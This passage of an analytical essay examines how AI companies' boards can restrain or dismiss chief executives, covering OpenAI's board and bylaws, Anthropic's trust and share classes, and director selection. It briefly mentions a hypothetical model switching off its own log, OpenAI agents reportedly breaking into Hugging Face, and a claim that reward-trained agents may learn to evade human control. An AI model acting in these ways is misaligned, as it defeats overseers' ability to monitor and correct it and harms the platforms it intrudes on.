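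The example also assumes somebody calls the vote. A director who puts the chance of winning at 36% may decide to wait, as Sutskever said he did, and the chance of dismissal is zero during the wait.

### OpenAI's board since Altman's return

For OpenAI, a useful version of the co-option measure counts only outside directors and starts from Altman's return in November 2023. It includes the two who joined as part of the settlement that brought him back.

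| Date | Outside directors on the nonprofit's board | Joined with or after Altman's return |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor | 2 of 3 |
| March 2024 | The same three, plus Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo | 5 of 6 |
| May 2026 | D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Seligman, Taylor | 6 of 7 |
| After September 2026 | The same seven, plus Paul Christiano, David Vélez and Robin Vince | 9 of 10 |

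NTD listed the March 2024 board, and GeekWire listed the May 2026 board. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Vélez and Vince, who both run banks, in July and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September. The last row assumes that nobody has left since. The same assumption gives 7 of 8 for the commercial company's board, where Kolter and Christiano are non-voting observers.

D'Angelo is the only outside director left from before the dismissal. He joined in April 2018, before Altman became chief executive in 2019, so the current figures are the same if counted from Altman's first appointment.

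The count shows when directors joined but doesn't prove anything about their loyalty. Toner joined in 2021, while Altman was chief executive, and was one of the four directors who removed him. Altman also didn't suggest every later candidate. According to GeekWire, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested Desmond-Hellmann in November 2023. A figure of 9 in 10 is a good reason to examine each director's ties, but it can't replace that examination.

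Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*, summarises an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, of the votes needed to dismiss Altman. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Since then, dismissal has required two-thirds of the commercial board's directors who are not employees.

In May 2026 the board had six voting directors besides Altman, so the two-thirds rule required four votes to dismiss him, the same number as a simple majority of all seven. After Vélez and Vince joined, the rule required six of the eight other directors, while a simple majority of all nine would be five. Three outside directors can now block a dismissal, whereas four would have to side with Altman to block one under a simple majority rule.

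Drecksler reports Schizer as saying in May that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job. Under the rule as described, he would have needed three, because his own vote didn't count and four of the remaining six votes is exactly two-thirds. Two would be enough only if the rule required more than two-thirds. Because the wording can change the number of directors needed, anyone checking the rule needs its exact text.

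Sutskever testified that the 2023 process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced. Requiring wider agreement makes a hasty dismissal less likely, which is a reasonable argument for a higher threshold. But a higher threshold also lets a minority protect a chief executive whom most of the outside directors no longer trust.

The OpenAI Foundation might be able to get round such a minority by replacing the commercial company's directors, which OpenAI says it can do at any time. If nobody has left, the Foundation's board has eleven members, including Altman. Suppose five of the commercial directors want to dismiss him and fall one vote short. If the Foundation's board can act by a simple majority, those five would need only one more vote there, from Kolter or Christiano, neither of whom has a vote on the commercial board. The six could then replace the directors who had blocked the dismissal.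 Since Kolter or Christiano could decide the outcome, there is good reason to check their ties as carefully as anyone else's.

### Whether the directors could use their votes

Even directors with enough votes need to be able to discuss the problem and reach a decision. The first thing to check is who chairs the board, because the chair usually decides when it meets. In November 2023, OpenAI's chair was Brockman, who was also the company's president. Fortune (2023) reported that he didn't know in advance about the meeting to fire Altman. The other directors managed to act without their chair, but a less determined group might not have tried.

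Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that Taylor, an outside director, now chairs both of OpenAI's boards. An executive in that role would have to put their own boss's dismissal on the agenda, which an outside chair does not. But because Taylor chairs both boards, the independence of both depends partly on his, and the directors need a way to meet if he refuses to call a meeting.

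The company's bylaws should give directors a way to call a board meeting without the chief executive. The early bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California let the president or any two directors call a special meeting of the nonprofit's board. Every director had to receive 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but didn't have to state the purpose.

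Letting any two directors call a meeting is a sensible rule, because the chief executive can't prevent the meeting and one director with a grudge can't keep calling meetings alone. The notice period is harder to get right. Two days gives directors time to read the evidence, but it also gives a chief executive who guesses the purpose time to start lobbying.

Those bylaws also let the directors act without a meeting in some matters. The directors were the nonprofit's only members, and members could remove a director without notice, by written consent, if as many signed as would be needed to win a vote with everyone present, which meant four on a board of six. The bylaws limited the board to seven directors, so OpenAI must have changed at least part of them before 2023. Anyone checking a board should therefore ask for the current bylaws with every amendment, and for the rules on removing the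 chief executive as an officer, which may differ from those on removing a director.

Outside directors also need regular meetings without the chief executive or other managers. If they meet alone only in a crisis, the chief executive will know something is wrong whenever they call a meeting. Holding a private session after every ordinary board meeting avoids this, even if the session often lasts only ten minutes. The checker should ask how many sessions took place in the past year, who attended and who told the chief executive what the directors had discussed. If the company's chief lawyer stays to take notes, the directors are not really alone, because the lawyer usually reports to the chief executive.

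It also helps to know how often the board changes or refuses management's proposals. Directors often get their way before the formal vote, so a useful record tracks each proposal from management's first draft to its final form, including what the directors asked for.

Suppose the board of Ruth Adler's AI company considered 30 important proposals in two years. It approved 26 as submitted, delayed two office leases and reduced two budgets. Those four changes may be weak evidence that the board could overrule the chief executive, because none involved the six model releases, which the chief executive cared about most. The board approved all six without changing a date or adding a test.

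The record could have an innocent explanation, since the chief executive may know what the directors will accept and drop weak plans before they reach the board. If so, the outside directors should be able to name a release that management delayed or changed because it expected them to object, and the earlier drafts should confirm it. The checker should ask each director separately. If none of them can name one, the six approvals look much more like deference.

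## Deciding who chooses the directors

A board that never overrules its chief executive may need different members, and only the people who control its seats can make that change. One group may propose candidates, another may approve them, and a third may have the power to remove a director before the term ends. A chief executive who controls one of these steps can influence directors whom somebody else chose. For example, a director has a reason to keep quiet if the chief executive can remove them at short notice, even if the chief executive had no part in appointing them.

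### Five ways to fill a seat

| Who chooses | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can remove | How a chief executive can still influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The existing board | Any director | The existing directors | The other directors | Votes as a director, or waits for opponents to retire |
| A committee of outside directors | The committee | Usually the stockholders | The stockholders | Suggests names, briefs the committee, discourages candidates |
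| A controlling founder | The founder, often through the board | The founder | The founder | Needs no other influence if also the founder |
| Outside trustees | The trustees | The trustees | The trustees | Recommends people, supplies information, offers trustees jobs |
| Other shareholders, in a separate vote | The board or large investors | Shareholders other than the founder | The same shareholders, if the charter says so | Shapes the list of candidates, lobbies investors |

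Many charities' boards elect their own successors. The OpenAI Foundation's board, for example, fills its own vacancies, and the foundation appoints the commercial company's directors. Ordinary retirements can permanently change the majority on such a board. Suppose it has nine members, of whom five are independent and four, including the chief executive, vote together. When one independent director retires, the board is tied four to four and cannot fill the seat. When a second retires, the chief executive's side has a four-to-three majority and fills both seats with allies, which gives it six of the nine votes. A chief executive whom the company badly needs can influence the board's membership faster, as Altman did when he had a say in choosing OpenAI's new board in November 2023.

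At companies with stockholders, the nominating committee usually has more influence over who becomes a director than the stockholder vote does. Under Delaware's default rule, a candidate with no rival needs only one vote to win, though many large companies have adopted stricter rules. The chief executive can influence the committee without sitting on it. Its members may know few AI researchers and ask the chief executive for names, or a search firm that also works for management may draw up the list of candidates.

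Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied director appointments at large American companies. When the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or the company had no such committee, new directors were less often independent and more often had conflicts of interest. Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of an independent director when the chief executive had been involved, so investors seem to have given that director's independence less weight. The study doesn't prove that changing the committee would change the board, because a dominant chief executive might cause both the weak committee and the friendly appointments.

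### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic has both outside trustees and controlling founders. It went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) describes them, based on the prospectus, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of seven |
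| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, and the co-founders | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

The prospectus therefore warns that people who buy shares in the offering generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". The founders keep their 50.1% of the vote even if the company issues more shares or they give away nearly all their own stock.

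A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the founders' share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control it alone. While all seven founders remain, a majority is four, and Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need two more founders to choose the three directors. This restrains him more than if he held the votes alone, but the restraint is weaker if the other founders work for him. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

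Both Amodeis are directors, and Daniela chairs the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director on the board shortly before the listing. Holders of ordinary shares had elected the Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture-capital firm Spark Capital. The trustees had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps resigned from the trustees' fourth seat in May 2026, and it was still empty when the company filed its prospectus in October.

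The vacancy on the seven-seat board left three directors elected by the trustees and three by others, so the trustees' directors were no longer a majority. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over releasing a model, his side would have won. A body that can appoint a majority has to use that power promptly, and a deadline of 60 or 90 days for filling each seat would ensure this.

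Even on a full board, if the three founder-elected directors supported the chief executive, all four of the trustees' directors would have to vote to dismiss him. The trustees could try to replace a director who sided with him, but they do not have complete control over all four seats.

One of the four is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trustees' choice for that seat and put the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a nominating committee made up of independent directors.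 Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's power was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also let her help decide whether to challenge the trustees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Protecting a single seat could be enough to give the chief executive a majority on the board. Suppose the designated director comes to side with the chief executive, and the trustees try to remove that director. If the committee objects and the employees vote to keep the director, the chief executive has four of seven votes. The employees might side with the trustees instead, and there is some merit in asking them, since they may know more about the company's conduct than any trustee does. But they work under the chief executive,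 and many will own shares. They may be able to protect a chief executive by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to reverse their board's decision in 2023.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they act mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. The company must also warn them before taking certain major steps, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. A warning helps only if the trustees can persuade or replace directors before the step is complete.

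### Whether the founders chose their own supervisors

Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first five trustees in 2023. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing them could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

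The objection was strongest at the start, when the trustees owed their positions to the people whose board they would help to elect. But somebody had to choose the first trustees, and the founders kept no formal right to choose the next ones. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Of the original five, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee in October 2026. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with his work at the research organisation RAND, and that Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs,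 a Harvard physicist.

Their arrival weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A self-electing group can preserve its founders' preferences long after its first members have left, because members choose their own successors. Short terms protect the public from a bad trustee only if the other trustees are willing to refuse a renewal, and they also make it easy to drop a trustee who annoys the rest.

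The growth of the trust's power is better evidence that the company meant the arrangement seriously. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, describes how the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. By 2026, they could elect four of seven. Anthropic has not yet had a public dispute in which the trustees removed a director whom the founders wanted to keep, so nobody knows how the power would work in one.

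Anthropic designed the trust to insulate its trustees from financial interest in the company, which should remove the most obvious reason for them to favour a profitable release. A trustee could still leave to work for the company, however. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, did so in August 2026, becoming Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

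Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that the company may offer one of them a senior job. Lin found similar later rewards among directors who had negotiated with controlling stockholders. The prospect of such a job is now a more serious concern than who chose the trustees in 2023, and easier to fix. Anthropic could bar trustees from working for the company, or for a business its founders control, for two or three years after they leave the trust.

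The founders might also weaken the trust by changing its rules. In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The reason was sensible, since an untested arrangement might have serious faults that the trustees would refuse to correct.

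The founders' new share makes the details of any such provision more important. If a change needed 75% of all votes and the founders' 50.1% counted, they would need only about half of the remaining votes to overrule the trustees. If their share did not count, they would have to persuade many more outside investors. loops found no override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trustees can elect. Anyone assessing the trust would need to read both documents and check whose votes count towards an amendment.

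Once Anthropic's founders leave and their special share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. A new majority of investors would then need longer to take over the board. Directors would also have more time in their seats, whether or not they are independent.

### When the chief executive can replace the board

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has the powers that Anthropic divides. He is chief executive and chair, and holds around 60% of the votes through shares that mostly carry ten votes each, so he can elect every director without any other stockholder's support. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. He is SpaceX's chief executive and has long held a majority of its votes.

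Independent directors at such a company have the same legal powers as any other directors, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. But the founder can then remove them and elect directors who will reverse the dismissal. In Delaware, unless the company's charter forbids it, a majority holder can usually do this by signing a written consent, without waiting for a meeting, so the dismissal might be reversed within a day.

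In 2018, directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to take voting control from National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, which owned about a tenth of CBS but held about 80% of its votes. A special committee feared that the family would force a merger, and proposed ending its majority by issuing new voting shares. The committee asked a Delaware court to stop National Amusements from interfering before the board could meet. The court refused, partly because a controlling stockholder is normally entitled to protect its control, and the two sides later settled. Directors who want to restrain a founder therefore need to obtain the power to do so before a dispute begins.

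Directors have more leverage when the founder wants something from them. If a founder sells another business to the company, under SB 21 approval by disinterested directors can protect the deal from a lawsuit. The founder may accept a lower price to get that protection. A founder who wants to release a model doesn't need such approval.

Even that leverage depends on the directors' loyalty. In 2016, Zuckerberg wanted Facebook, as Meta was then called, to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away much of his stock and keep control. A committee of three outside directors negotiated with him. Stockholders sued, and messages disclosed in the case showed that one of the three, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had texted Zuckerberg during the committee's discussions to tell him how it was responding to his arguments. The lawsuit led Facebook to drop the plan in 2017, shortly before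 the trial, but the company never had to admit that the committee had failed.

A director who cannot win a vote can still resign in public. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must report the disagreement and publish any letter the director writes about it. A letter describing an ignored safety warning would reach investors, regulators and the press within days. But a director can use this power only once, and the founder then fills the empty seat. Directors who leave quietly, citing other commitments, give up the chance to make their disagreement public.

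Stockholders' lawsuits are a weaker restraint at some companies than they were at Facebook. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require stockholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

An independent director at a founder-controlled company is more like an adviser who can raise an alarm than a supervisor. Such a director can still be useful, particularly if the founder listens. But the board is not a dependable safeguard against the founder, even if every other director is a stranger to them.

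### Giving other shareholders a separate vote

Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed a way to make independent directors at controlled companies more independent in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017). They argued that independence tests miss the main problem at these companies. A director with no ties to the controlling stockholder may still depend on that person for appointment and renewal, and so have a reason to please them, while the other investors can't reward or punish the director.

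They proposed making some independent directors accountable to investors other than the controlling stockholder. A modest version lets those investors veto an appointment or renewal, and a stronger one lets them nominate or elect the director. These "enhanced-independence" directors would take the lead when the controlling stockholder's interests conflict with everyone else's, for example over pay or a deal with the founder's other company. The controlling stockholder would keep control of ordinary business decisions.

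Delaware law already allows a company's charter to give a class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, as Anthropic's does for its trust. Only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, and if one leaves, any remaining directors elected by the class normally fill the vacancy. A founder with 60% of the total votes could not dismiss a director elected by the public's shares just for being difficult. But a founder who controls the charter has little reason to grant such a right. Investors would have to ask for it when the company needs their money, or a stock exchange or legislature would have to impose it.

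Britain has required a milder form since 2014. If a shareholder, alone or with allies, controls 30% or more of the votes at a company in the main listing category, each independent director has to win both a vote of all shareholders and a separate vote that excludes the controlling shareholder. If a founder with 60% of the votes supports a candidate whom three-quarters of the other shareholders oppose, the candidate wins the first vote with 70% but loses the second with 25%.

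The company may then propose the same candidate again between 90 and 120 days later, in a single vote of all the shareholders. The founder wins that vote without anyone else's support. The British rule therefore causes delay and public embarrassment but gives the other investors no lasting veto. It also doesn't restrict removal. Under British company law a simple majority of votes can dismiss a director, so a founder can accept a director whom the other investors like and remove that director after the first serious argument.

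If other shareholders elect two directors out of nine, there is little risk of the deadlock that critics of separate votes often predict, because those two cannot block ordinary business. If the two can veto the founder's own deals, a disagreement stops the deal, which is often tolerable. Deadlock is more likely over filling the seats, when the founder's side controls the nominations and the other investors reject every candidate. The charter could let the previous director stay for up to a year and then let large investors propose someone.

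A better objection is that outside shareholders may prevent a founder from carrying out a plan that others don't yet understand. Hamdani himself defended founder control for this reason in an earlier article with Zohar Goshen. Some evidence suggests that investors do well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter for technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors are already eager to buy, so the better companies may be the ones where founders keep control. In any case, a separate vote on a few board seats would leave the founder in charge of strategy.

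Many shareholders also know little about the candidates. A fund that owns stock in thousands of companies may follow a voting adviser's recommendation, and individuals often don't vote. Shareholders can judge a director more easily at renewal than at first appointment, because by then the director has a record. This favours the version in which a committee finds the candidates and the other shareholders can refuse to keep them, provided the record shows how the director handled conflicts with the founder.

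An AI company's shareholders other than the founder also want to make money, so the directors they elect may be no more willing than the founder to delay a profitable model. Trustees who own no stock are better suited to choosing the directors who decide on safety, if the trustees can also remove those directors and have reliable information. Shareholders could elect the directors who review the founder's deals, and trustees could elect those who can halt a release.

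### The chief executive's part

The chief executive should have a part in the search for directors but not control it. The chief executive may know the best candidates, may know that one of them is secretly negotiating with a competitor, and will have to work with whoever is appointed. A good rule lets the chief executive suggest and meet candidates, but not draw up the list or veto anyone on it.

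In practice, the people who make the appointment should follow these steps:

1. They write down what the board lacks before anyone discusses names, and hire any search firm themselves. The firm should not be working for management.
2. They accept suggestions from anyone, including the chief executive, and record who suggested each person.
3. They check the candidates' ties and choose the finalists without the chief executive.
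4. They let the chief executive meet the finalists and comment in writing. They investigate any factual concern, but do not treat a preference as an objection.
5. They decide without the chief executive in the room, and the chief executive does not vote.

The same limits should apply to renewals and removals, because a chief executive who cannot choose a director may still try to remove one. They should also cover the chief executive's relatives and subordinates. Under this rule, Daniela Amodei could suggest and meet candidates for Anthropic's board but not sit on its nominating committee.

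The record of who suggested whom lets outsiders check whether the company follows the rule. If the chief executive suggested two of the last eight people appointed, the process is probably working, but if it was seven, the committee may only be approving the chief executive's list. Some chief executives will also in effect veto a candidate by threatening to resign if that person joins. The committee should then ask the chief executive for the reason in writing and show it to the whole board.

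A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore all of this, because a board policy cannot stop stockholders from voting as they like. Such a founder would have to sign a binding agreement to vote for the committee's candidates for certain seats and not to remove those directors without cause. Investors should ask for the agreement before they buy shares, and check that the founder cannot cancel it alone.

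Suppose the chief executive of an AI company suggests Ruth Adler, the old friend, for an empty seat. The committee records the suggestion, checks her ties and rejects her. It then chooses a former aviation regulator as its preferred candidate. After meeting the regulator, the chief executive objects that she doesn't understand start-ups and would slow the company down. The committee asks for an example of poor judgment in her career, and the chief executive cannot give one. The committee notes that she may need help learning the business, and appoints her.

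## Recruiting directors who can challenge, and equipping them

The former aviation regulator whom the committee chose over Ruth Adler owes the chief executive nothing, but she has never read a test report on an AI model and knows nobody at the company. At her first meeting, she will be free to disagree with the chief executive but may not know enough to see what to challenge. A nominating committee that has ruled out candidates loyal to the chief executive still has to find capable ones, and the board then has to give them information, help and protection.

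### What to look for in a candidate

Technical knowledge of AI risk helps a director notice what a summary leaves out. After a model switched off its own log, the papers for Adler's board described this as a known issue with a fix under way. An expert would probably have asked how often it happened and whether anyone had found the cause.

Research on other industries partly supports appointing experts as directors. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found that companies manipulated their reported earnings less when independent directors on the audit committee had worked in the same industry. But *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse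 during it. Expertise may help directors detect a false account, but it may also make a risky plan look more attractive to them. An AI company should therefore look for people who have studied how AI systems fail, as well as people who have built them.

Someone who has run a large organisation knows what a dismissal involves, including a successor who is ready and an explanation that will satisfy the staff. But former chief executives may sympathise with the person they supervise. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *Why Do Firms Appoint CEOs as Outside Directors?*, found that investors welcomed a board's first such appointment, but that these directors generally made no difference to the company's performance or its chief executive's pay. People who have overseen large organisations without running them, such as regulators and auditors, may have much of the same knowledge but sympathise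 less with the chief executive.

A director who can afford to lose the seat can credibly threaten to resign. This favours the wealthy, but wealthy people in technology often have investments in common. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, points out that Adam D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all hold shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so a committee vetting him today would have strong evidence both for and against his independence. A company can widen the pool of candidates by paying directors enough to make time for the work, but not so much that they become unwilling to resign, as may have happened at Tesla.

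A director's reputation is harder to protect than their income. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors in Line*, surveyed directors of large American companies and found that those who had helped limit a chief executive's power were later snubbed on other boards. A candidate whose standing comes from science, public service or the law has less to fear than one who hopes for more board seats.

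According to surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, a board seat takes roughly 250 hours a year, so eight directors together supply about as much time as one full-time employee. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) found that when most of a company's outside directors held three or more board seats, the company was less profitable and its chief executive's job depended less on performance. Busy directors can still be valuable for their contacts and advice, and *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013) found that they benefited companies that had recently gone public, but a director who has to follow safety tests needs time more than contacts.

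The best evidence that a candidate will disagree openly is that they have already done so with someone who could hurt them. The committee should ask for an example and then call the person the candidate opposed. It should also find out what the candidate did after losing the argument, because colleagues stop listening to someone who objects to everything. A good record of dissent can also make a candidate unwelcome to the chief executive. Helen Toner said that a paper in which she compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI had infuriated Altman. She accused him of then lying to other directors to get her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

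### Why one dissenter is weak

Few candidates have all these qualities, so a committee might appoint a different person for each: an expert, an administrator and a known troublemaker. The troublemaker would probably achieve little, because colleagues can attribute a single director's objections to temperament, and the chief executive has only one person to win over or outlast.

Having even one ally makes it much easier to disagree with a group. In experiments the psychologist Solomon Asch described in 1955, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after a group of actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. The subjects agreed with the group in about 37% of their answers. When one other person in the room answered correctly, they went along with the group only a quarter as often. Asch's subjects were students answering questions with a clear right answer. A board's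 questions are less clear-cut, which probably makes it even harder to hold out alone.

Suppose that each director who is willing to challenge the chief executive has a 60% chance of noticing a particular problem and being free to raise it. The others may be ill, recused or persuaded by the explanation in the papers. The chance that at least two of them speak up is:

- with two such directors, 0.6² = 36%
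- with three, 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%
- with four, 82%

A third director raises the chance that at least two will dissent by 29 percentage points, and a fourth raises it by only 17, so a board that doesn't want a dissenter to be alone should aim for at least three. As with the votes on a dismissal, the actual chance is lower if the directors all rely on the same presentation.

### What OpenAI's board had and lacked in 2023

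Several directors on OpenAI's old board were willing to challenge the chief executive, and the board did dismiss him. What happened to that board supports the case for independent directors, but it also suggests that they can do little without other strengths.

Tasha McCauley and Toner both testified that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" that included lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from senior managers, The Mendocino Voice reported. Toner told the jury that the cause was a pattern relating to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than any single thing, according to Fortune (2026).

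In the 2024 interview that Hetzner describes, Toner said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She said Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation whenever the directors raised a concern, and that the four who dismissed him took years to decide they could no longer believe him. She called this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

These accounts come from people on the losing side of a bitter dispute. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he had sent it to the others before the vote, so the three accounts don't independently confirm one another. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and few people expected it to become famous. Still, if Toner is right about the explanations, the directors needed a way to check the first few of them. Their independence let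 them conclude that the chief executive was misleading them, but they reached that conclusion very late because they lacked their own sources of information.

They also lacked experience. Sutskever made this criticism himself, and *The year-long case against Altman*, an article on the minor news site The Slop, adds that he complained of "legal advice that wasn't very good". According to GeekWire, Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that the board's handling of the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he never got a specific explanation beyond its public statement. Nadella was hardly neutral, since Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was a defendant in the case, but his complaint is specific and plausible. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive has to persuade staff and investors within hours, and OpenAI's board had not prepared an explanation that could persuade them.

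The directors' alliance also broke up. Sutskever soon signed a letter calling for Altman's return because, as he later testified, he wanted to save the company from destruction.

The choice of new directors then overcorrected by giving too little weight to safety experience. A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she worried the new members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

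The old board's case shows that directors who are independent of the chief executive may still fail if they lack experience, information and allies. One case can't show which of these shortages did the most damage. A nominating committee should add those strengths without giving up independence or knowledge of the risks.

### Expertise and distance in a small field

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Few company directors have as much technical knowledge of AI risk. He led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining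 both of OpenAI's boards, but the Foundation announced that he would have a vote only on its own board. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

A career like this almost guarantees ties to other people in the field. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that Christiano once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Christiano later served as an Anthropic trustee. The research organisation METR began as a project of his nonprofit. In August 2026, METR published an outside investigation of OpenAI after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR's profile page, *Paul Christiano*, lists him as a former adviser and board member who is no longer affiliated, but OpenAI still has a director who founded the organisation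 that investigated it.

None of these is a tie to Altman. Friendship with a competitor's chief executive might even make Christiano more willing to criticise OpenAI, though it raises a different conflict if the board discusses Anthropic. His old job at OpenAI is more relevant. It ended more than three years ago, so it wouldn't count against him under the exchanges' employment tests. The stricter ten-year policy that ruled out Adler would disqualify him if he had reported directly to Altman, who became chief executive in 2019. The committee should ask him whether he did, and whether the two are friends.

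It is better for a board to accept directors whose professional ties to the chief executive are several years old and disclosed, because requiring complete strangers would exclude nearly everyone who has worked on these problems. The board should still refuse candidates with close friendships or current financial ties to the chief executive. It also helps to pair an AI expert with someone from another field, such as an aviation regulator. The regulator can ask why a test is acceptable without caring what other AI researchers think of her, and the expert can tell her whether the answer makes sense.

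Christiano's published reasons for joining are unusually blunt for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a precise model.

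Christiano gave two main reasons for the urgency. The first was that AI that fully automates AI research could produce more algorithmic progress within six months than the previous nine years had. The second was that developers train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to evade human control. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it "rises to the occasion", by slowing development if necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI companies by behaviour it can verify.

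The statement is good evidence that he will say unwelcome things, at least while he has no board seat to lose. On the forum LessWrong, where he also posted it as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one commenter argued that anyone associated with OpenAI in effect commits to not discussing the company honestly. Another thought it reasonable for some experts to give up their public voice for influence inside powerful institutions, as long as others stay outside.

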